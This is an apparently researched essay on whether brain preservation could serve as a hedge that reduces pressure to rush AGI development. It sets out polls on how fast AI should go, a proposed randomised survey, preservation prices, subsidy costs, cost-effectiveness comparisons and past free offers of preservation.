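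One commenter in the 2025 discussion wrote a program to compare the costs and benefits of signing up. Assuming that medicine would start to outpace ageing in 2030, the commenter calculated that signing up was not worth the money at any age, because few healthy people would die before the cure arrived and need preservation. People who expect AI to cure ageing very soon have the most reason to object to a delay, but they may see little point in buying the hedge unless they expect one.

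For someone who is already dying, though, short timelines may make preservation more attractive, as long as AGI goes well. Another commenter noted that an early AGI would shorten the time in storage, leaving fewer years in which an organisation could fail.

### What the public thinks about pace

Most Americans in the available polls want AI development to slow down. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed about 1,000 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Of these, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute, which has long called for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and 5% supported fast development without regulation.

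Most of these respondents prefer caution even though they will die someday, which counts against the idea that fear of death creates broad public pressure for faster AI development. But many may never have considered that AI could cure ageing, and some may not believe it could. The headline figures therefore don't show what people would choose if they thought they would die because of a delay.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30. This is slight evidence against the idea that people want AI mainly in order to survive, since older people might then be expected to be the keenest. But the question was about daily life, not the pace of AI development, and older people may simply be less familiar with the technology. Older Britons were also much less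 willing than younger ones to be preserved, so perhaps many old people aren't looking for a way to live much longer.

Illness would be a better test than age, but no published poll appears to compare the views of seriously ill and healthy people on how fast AI should go. People at high risk of serious illness don't necessarily want faster AI. The computer scientist Emma Pierson learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and she had dreamed of using AI to detect cancer. But in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she would rather live with the risk than have AI develop at its present speed.

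Fear of death can also be a reason for caution. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but a survey could easily check it. He argues that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

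### How to test the effect directly

No published study appears to have tested whether offering people preservation changes what they think about the pace of AI. A randomised survey could test this fairly cheaply.

Everyone would read the same short description of a choice. Superintelligence could cure ageing and nearly all disease, but if launched today it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The risk would fall by a tenth with each year of waiting. Before answering any questions, each person would read one of four further passages, chosen at random:

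- **Comparison:** a passage of similar length about organ donation, which also mentions death but offers the reader no way to avoid it.
- **Preservation for one:** an offer of free preservation at a local hospital, with a 50% chance of eventual revival if AI goes well.
- **Preservation for the family:** the same offer, extended to the reader's parents, partner and children.
- **A drug:** a treatment that would keep the reader and the same relatives in their present health for 20 years.

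The researchers would then ask how many years the world should wait, what risk people would accept at launch, and whether they support slowing AI down in real life. For someone of average life expectancy who cares only about surviving, the timing model predicts that a 50% chance of revival should lengthen the preferred wait from 0.7 years to 7.4. Many people would no doubt want to wait longer than 0.7 years whatever they read, so the difference between the groups would matter more than either group's answers alone.

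The drug is included because people might not respond to preservation for two reasons. They might not care about mortality when they think about AI, or they might care but not believe in preservation. Comparing the groups would help separate these explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither preservation nor the drug changes views | Mortality has little influence on opinions about pace |
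| Only the drug changes views | People care about mortality but don't trust or want preservation |
| Both change views | The hedge works, at least for hypothetical choices |
| Only the family offer and the drug change views | People hurry for their relatives' sake more than their own |
| Preservation makes people want AI sooner | It increases the appeal of the future more than it reduces the fear of missing it |

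The survey should also ask people how likely they think preservation is to work for them, since telling them the chance is 50% won't make them believe it. If the offer of preservation changes views only among those who find it credible, better laboratory evidence could strengthen the effect. Researchers would need to compare believers and sceptics carefully, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

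If 64% of the comparison group supported a slowdown, the survey would need about 1,500 people in each of its four groups, or 6,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. It should recruit extra people who are over 70 or have life-threatening illnesses, since they have the most to lose from waiting and ordinary samples contain too few of them to study separately.

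A public survey would test the hedge as an argument in public debate. To learn whether it could affect the race to build AI, researchers would have to ask people who build AI the same questions and let them answer anonymously. Far fewer of them would take part, but about 375 in each group would be enough to detect a change of ten percentage points. Even a clear result would be based on a hypothetical offer, and engineers who say the world should wait may still keep building AI. A stronger test would give real preservation contracts to randomly selected volunteers and follow them and the other volunteers for several years, recording what they work on and which policies they support.

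## Proposals to fund or subsidise preservation, and what they would cost

Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks preservation could help slow the AI race for a negligible fraction of the money now going to Anthropic or OpenAI. Whether he is right about the cost depends on what the money is spent on. A donor could pay for research, for preserving members of the public or for preserving AI developers, or could campaign to change the laws and hospital routines that make good preservation rare. These options would cost anywhere from under a million dollars to trillions a year.

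### Who has proposed what

Funding for research has the most support. In 2022 Song asked Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out where donations do the most good), to back clinical trials, better brain banks and partnerships with hospitals. She thought a robust preservation programme could exist in as little as five years. Open Philanthropy had already told her that it found the idea interesting but had no specialists who could judge it.

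Andrew McKenzie has argued to the same movement that donors should fund preserving people as well as research into how to do it. Nobody seems to have published a costed plan for offering preservation to the general public.

Paying for AI developers' preservation arrangements in order to slow AI is so far only hypothetical. The closest thing to a proposal comes from the discussion of Harms's study of Nectome, where one participant thought that tech employees who expect AI to transform the world soon should buy a transferable preservation in case someone they love becomes terminally ill. But the employees would pay for it themselves, and the aim was to save a loved one rather than to slow AI.

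Employers could also pay. Aschwin de Wolf, the editor of Alcor's Cryonics Magazine, suggested there in 2015 that companies offer cryonics alongside health insurance. They could adapt the life insurance many already provide, and staff who left could keep the arrangement. Numerai, a hedge fund that trades using AI, announced such a benefit in May 2017. According to Employee Benefits, the fund pays through life insurance and Alcor would carry out the preservation. Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, had signed up a few months earlier. He told IBTimes UK's *Company offers its employees bonus of eternal life with cryonic freezing perk* that other employees agreed a small chance of revival was worth having. Numerai isn't trying to build AGI, so it is a precedent only for the funding method.

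Advocates have wished for legal reform more than they have campaigned for it. Harms would like paramedics to continue CPR after legal death and every hospital to have a perfusion facility. Hayworth once imagined doctors in 2030 offering aldehyde fixation, as a lawful form of euthanasia, to a patient with early Alzheimer's disease. That would let technicians start while the heart was still beating, as Song did with her prize-winning animals. But one of Song's colleagues says in the discussion of *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that nobody has seriously considered creating a legal exception for it.

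### What it costs now

| Provider | Brain or head | Whole body | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks | $45,000 | $100,000 | Free to sign up |
| Alcor (older prices) | $80,000 | $200,000 | $525 a year |
| Tomorrow Bio | – | about €200,000 | €50 a month |
| Cryonics Institute (2013) | – | $28,000 plus transport | – |

Sparks Brain Preservation spends most of its $45,000 fee on reaching the patient quickly, which usually means flying technicians to a funeral home. Members who have paid dues for two years get a 20% discount.

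INSEAD's *From inequality to immortality* gives Alcor's prices for membership and for preserving a whole body. It also lists surcharges of $10,000 for most people outside the United States and Canada and $50,000 for people in China. Tomorrow Bio's monthly fee comes from Fortune in 2024, and its price for preserving a body comes from Williams's 2026 report on its patients.

Nectome sells transferable preservations in advance, and in *Less Dead* it calls them "as cheap as they'll ever be". One prospective customer asked whether the procedure would always cost as much as a house. Nectome's rough price for preserving a dog is $50,000. In addition to the preservation fee, a human client would have to pay the doctors and buy assisted-dying drugs, which Harms estimates would cost about $700.

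Most people spread the cost over a lifetime, and estimates of the total differ widely. In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky reported paying $120 a year to the Cryonics Institute and $180 a year to an insurer. In *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, Darwin guessed that a 35-year-old who chose whole-body preservation at Alcor would give up $500,000 to $750,000 in 2010 dollars, counting what the dues and premiums could have earned as investments.

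One Alcor member replied that he was paying $115 a month. Investing that amount every month for 50 years would produce about $290,000 at 5% interest and $560,000 at 7%, so Darwin's guess holds only for someone who lives a long time and earns good returns. Someone who expects AGI within 20 years would pay only $27,600 before it arrived. People who expect AGI soon would therefore pay the least for the hedge, but they are also the least likely to need it.

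### The bill for the public

Preserving the brains of all 60 million people who die each year would cost $2.7 trillion at Sparks' price, or $270 billion if one in ten accepted. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. Subsidising preservation for everyone would cost nearly seven times that amount, and 10% uptake would cost about two-thirds of it.

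That spending would add little to the best length of time to delay AGI. In the timing model's 20% case, 10% uptake lengthens the best delay by only five months, even if preservation works half the time.

Uptake might well be lower even if the procedure were free. At the 4% that YouGov found among older Britons, the subsidy would cost $108 billion a year and justify about two extra months.

The price would presumably fall with scale, because fixed costs would be spread over more cases. Sparks' past prices give some idea of how far. A few years ago, under an earlier name, it charged $1,000 to store a brain in preservative fluid. Initial work by a local funeral director or pathologist brought the total to perhaps $3,000 to $10,000. Advocates have put the long-term cost of storing a brain in fluid at around $300.

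Cold storage is more expensive, though not by as much as the advertised prices suggest. A reader commenting on Nectome's newsletter put Alcor's yearly cost per body at $620, including $180 for liquid nitrogen, and guessed that Nectome's warmer storage might cost $100 a year, or $10 with enough clients. Nectome plans an endowment of 100 times the yearly cost. On that basis, the sum needed in advance would be $62,000 at Alcor's cost, $10,000 at $100 a year and $1,000 at $10 a year.

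Starting preservation quickly after death is harder to do cheaply. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each needed a round-the-clock perfusion team costing $2 million a year (an invented but modest figure), the teams would cost $12 billion a year, or about $4,000 for each of the roughly three million Americans who die annually. They would also miss most people who die at home.

A cheap preservation procedure can restore more people per dollar than an expensive one and still be a poor hedge for each person. Suppose local staff could preserve a brain for $5,000 with a 4% chance of eventual restoration, while a planned preservation costs $45,000 and has a 17% chance. These chances are the examples worked out earlier from the neuroscientists' survey. On average, the cheap version would cost $125,000 per person restored and the planned one about $265,000. A charity trying to restore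 as many people as possible should therefore fund the cheap version, but someone deciding whether to risk waiting for AGI will care that the planned one gives them about four times the chance of being restored.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

McKenzie's case depends on how long a restored person might live. He measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in good health. He supposes that preservation costs $10,000 and that success would give the person 10,000 QALYs. Even with a 1% chance of success, each QALY would cost $100, about the same as he estimates for malaria nets.

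The cost per year of life depends heavily on the assumptions. At Sparks' price, and with the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, it is about $3,200 if the chance of success is 1%. At 17% it falls to $190, which is again close to the figure for malaria nets. McKenzie, who has studied the subject for years, says he doesn't know how anyone arrives at a probability. He also leaves out any effect preservation might have on how far ahead people plan, because it would be so hard to estimate. The hedge argument depends on a similar effect.

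One reply compared preservation with preventing extinction, counting only people already alive. A project that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. If it cost $100 million to $1 billion, that would be $125 to $1,250 per person saved. Preservation that costs $45,000 and has a 50% chance of success would cost $90,000 per person saved, at least 72 times as much. McKenzie largely conceded the point.

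The critic also had doubts, because some ways of preventing extinction, such as refuges, would save the species while nearly everyone died. The true cost of saving people now alive by preventing extinction might therefore be 10 or 100 times higher, which would make preservation competitive at best.

Those figures can also show how much a subsidy would have to reduce AI risk to be worth choosing over direct safety work. The last column expresses this reduction as a delay, assuming the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

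| Programme | Cost | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) | Delay that would achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $50 million | 0.0005 to 0.005 | Under a day |
| Contracts for 10,000 AI developers | $450 million | 0.0045 to 0.045 | 1 to 8 days |
| One year of subsidy, 1% uptake | $27 billion | 0.27 to 2.7 | 7 weeks to 1.4 years |
| One year of subsidy, 10% uptake | $270 billion | 2.7 to 27 | 1.4 years or more |

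The subsidy would also benefit the people it restored, but counting them barely changes these results. At 10% uptake and a 50% chance of restoration, a year's subsidy would restore three million people, which is worth about as much as cutting the risk by 0.04 percentage points.

The developers' contracts look like a reasonable gamble. Even at the demanding end of the range, a 2% chance of delaying a launch by one year would nearly justify them. The larger subsidies appear to fall far short of this standard, but it is too strict for them, since safety researchers could hardly spend $270 billion as productively as their next $100 million.

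In the timing model's 20% case, a one-year delay leaves people now alive about as well off as no delay, because the lives lost while waiting cancel out the extra safety. Preservation contracts for 10,000 developers wouldn't change that for everyone else. To justify paying for delay, a donor who holds a person-affecting view would need to think the risk is higher, expect faster progress on safety, or start to care about future generations as well.

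Bostrom would rather see progress in longevity medicine than in preservation, because people would use it more readily. Effective altruists have also disagreed about this. One essay suggested that the Brain Preservation Foundation might be a better place to donate than SENS, which researches ageing. Preservation is the smaller field, and McKenzie thought that fewer than ten people worldwide were researching it full time.

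Critics have also questioned the donors' motives. One effective altruist suspected self-interest, having met people who defended cryonics as a charitable cause and bought it for themselves, but nobody who had bought it for someone else. There are several counterexamples, which also help show whether price deters people.

### When preservation was free

Effective altruists have shared a story in which someone gave away an Alcor membership by lottery and the winner never finished signing up. If true, it would suggest that price isn't the main barrier. But the person who told it was recalling something from Mike Darwin's blog, and gave no name, date or link.

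Darwin's *Three Strikes and You're Out!* describes a free offer that failed, though it involved no lottery. In 1978 Darwin took the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl to dinner at a convention in Louisville and offered him a free preservation. Pohl, a friend of Ettinger's, declined. Darwin repeated the offer in 2011, after Ettinger's death, and Pohl declined again, quoting a poem in which a man remade from the same atoms "would be another thing". He had also worried about being cut off from everyone he knew, and neither objection concerned money.

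In the best-documented giveaway, *Omni* magazine offered a free preservation as the prize in an essay contest in the early 1990s. James Baglivo won at the age of 22, and Alcor's *A-1624, James Baglivo, Patient 140* records that he did complete his arrangements, in January 1996, about two or three years after winning. The lottery story may be a garbled memory of this delay.

Alcor bought Baglivo a $120,000 life insurance policy, then heard nothing from him for ten years. In 2015, when he was 44, a nurse noticed his Alcor bracelet about two hours after doctors had declared him dead. Alcor persuaded the medical examiner to cancel an autopsy, flew in a team and perfused his brain that night. Paying for his contract made his preservation possible but didn't ensure that a team reached him in time.

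Some people who are dying already want preservation but can't afford it, and charity has made it possible for a few of them. Mike Perry described several cases in Cryonics Magazine in 2016. Kim Suozzi, a 23-year-old with brain cancer, couldn't get life insurance, and donors helped her pay for Alcor to preserve her head in 2013. Donors also raised $28,000 for Aaron Winborn, a web developer with motor neurone disease. James Swayze, who was nearly quadriplegic and lived on disability benefits, secured his place in 2002 through a fund that Ettinger had started with an offer of $13,000.

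Fundraising did not always lead to preservation. Supporters were raising money for Marce Johnson, a longtime volunteer with Alzheimer's disease, when her family had her cremated. Part of that money went to William O'Rights, who had lung cancer and whose own appeal had stalled at $13,000 of the $30,000 he needed.

Ordinary discounts have had no clear effect on membership. Alcor cut its dues in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Membership fell by 0.9% in the first of those years, then grew by 4.0% and 4.4%. The 2015 cut was only about 1% for most members, so it is unlikely to explain that year's growth. Alcor approved 97 new members in 2015 but gained only 44 overall, because others died, cancelled or stopped paying. Its president, Max More, attributed some of the losses to financial reasons and noted that some applicants never finish the paperwork.

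Alcor also offers dying members up to $10,000 to move near its facility in Scottsdale, Arizona. The subsidy is well designed because a shorter journey reduces Alcor's costs and preserves the patient better.

Darwin thinks low credibility is the main reason so few people sign up. He also thinks many people don't enjoy their lives enough to want centuries more. He used to stop strangers on the American West Coast and ask whether they wanted a longer life, and says he was lucky if one in ten said yes. This wasn't a scientific survey, but it fits the polls in which most people turn down a much longer life.

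Price therefore seems to keep a small group of already convinced people from signing up for preservation, especially those who fall ill before buying insurance. Helping them pay would be humane and fairly cheap, but it would add little to worldwide uptake because most people aren't convinced enough for the price to matter.

### Money already given

The most productive gift so far may be the $100,000 that Saar Wilf, at first anonymously, gave to fund the Brain Preservation Prize. Song says the prize inspired her to develop aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation and led to millions of dollars of investment. It also gave her, as a junior researcher, a way to justify the project to her superiors.

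By March 2018 Nectome had also received nearly $1 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to Fortune (2018). The NIH funded the method for its value in studying the brain and its diseases, so the grant isn't evidence that the government wanted to preserve people.

The $550,000 that Nectome received on Critch's recommendation is the closest link between preservation and AI safety funding. Critch's Survival and Flourishing Fund grew out of Jaan Tallinn's philanthropy, and in 2025 it recommended $34 million in grants, including some to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other groups concerned with AI. Song describes Critch's decision in terms of the quality of the tissue and doesn't mention slowing AI.

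Private investors have put in much more. In 2025 Tomorrow Bio raised €5 million, and Until Labs, a San Francisco company working on reversible cryopreservation, raised $58 million in a round led by Thiel's Founders Fund. These sums are tiny compared with spending on AI. In 2025 the four big technology companies spent as much as Nectome's $550,000 about every 45 seconds.

### What could happen in time

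If Amodei's forecast of cures within five to ten years is right, a programme that needs 15 years to get going is of little use as a hedge.

A subsidy for the general public is probably impractical. Preserving 10% of the people who die each year worldwide would mean going from about 50 preservations a year to six million, which would take 17 years even if capacity doubled every year. More money can't quickly produce the trained teams needed, and few hospitals would welcome them at present.

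Changing the law could cost far less, and more respondents to the doctors' survey supported than opposed starting the procedure before the heart stops. But a campaign would have to start from nothing and change the law one jurisdiction at a time. Song instead fitted her procedure to existing law, which still took nine years.

Research could have an effect sooner because it can change people's beliefs before they need preservation. If researchers could read a songbird's song from its preserved brain, healthy people might be more willing to wait, even if no nearby hospital offered preservation yet. AI might speed up the analysis, but preservation research has often run late. Song's five-year forecast ends in 2027, and in spring 2026 Nectome had not yet preserved its first human client.

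Contracts for developers could start almost at once, since Sparks charges nothing to sign up. The full $450 million for 10,000 employees would fall due over many decades because most of them are young. If 0.2% died each year, the annual bill would be about $900,000. Covering two parents for each employee would cost perhaps another $22 million a year if 2.5% of the parents died annually, but it would address what may be the stronger reason for haste.

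The weakness of this plan is that nobody knows whether it would change any developer's behaviour. A trial could test this cheaply by giving real contracts to 375 randomly chosen volunteers from AI companies. It would cost about $34,000 a year in expected preservations, plus the cost of running the study.
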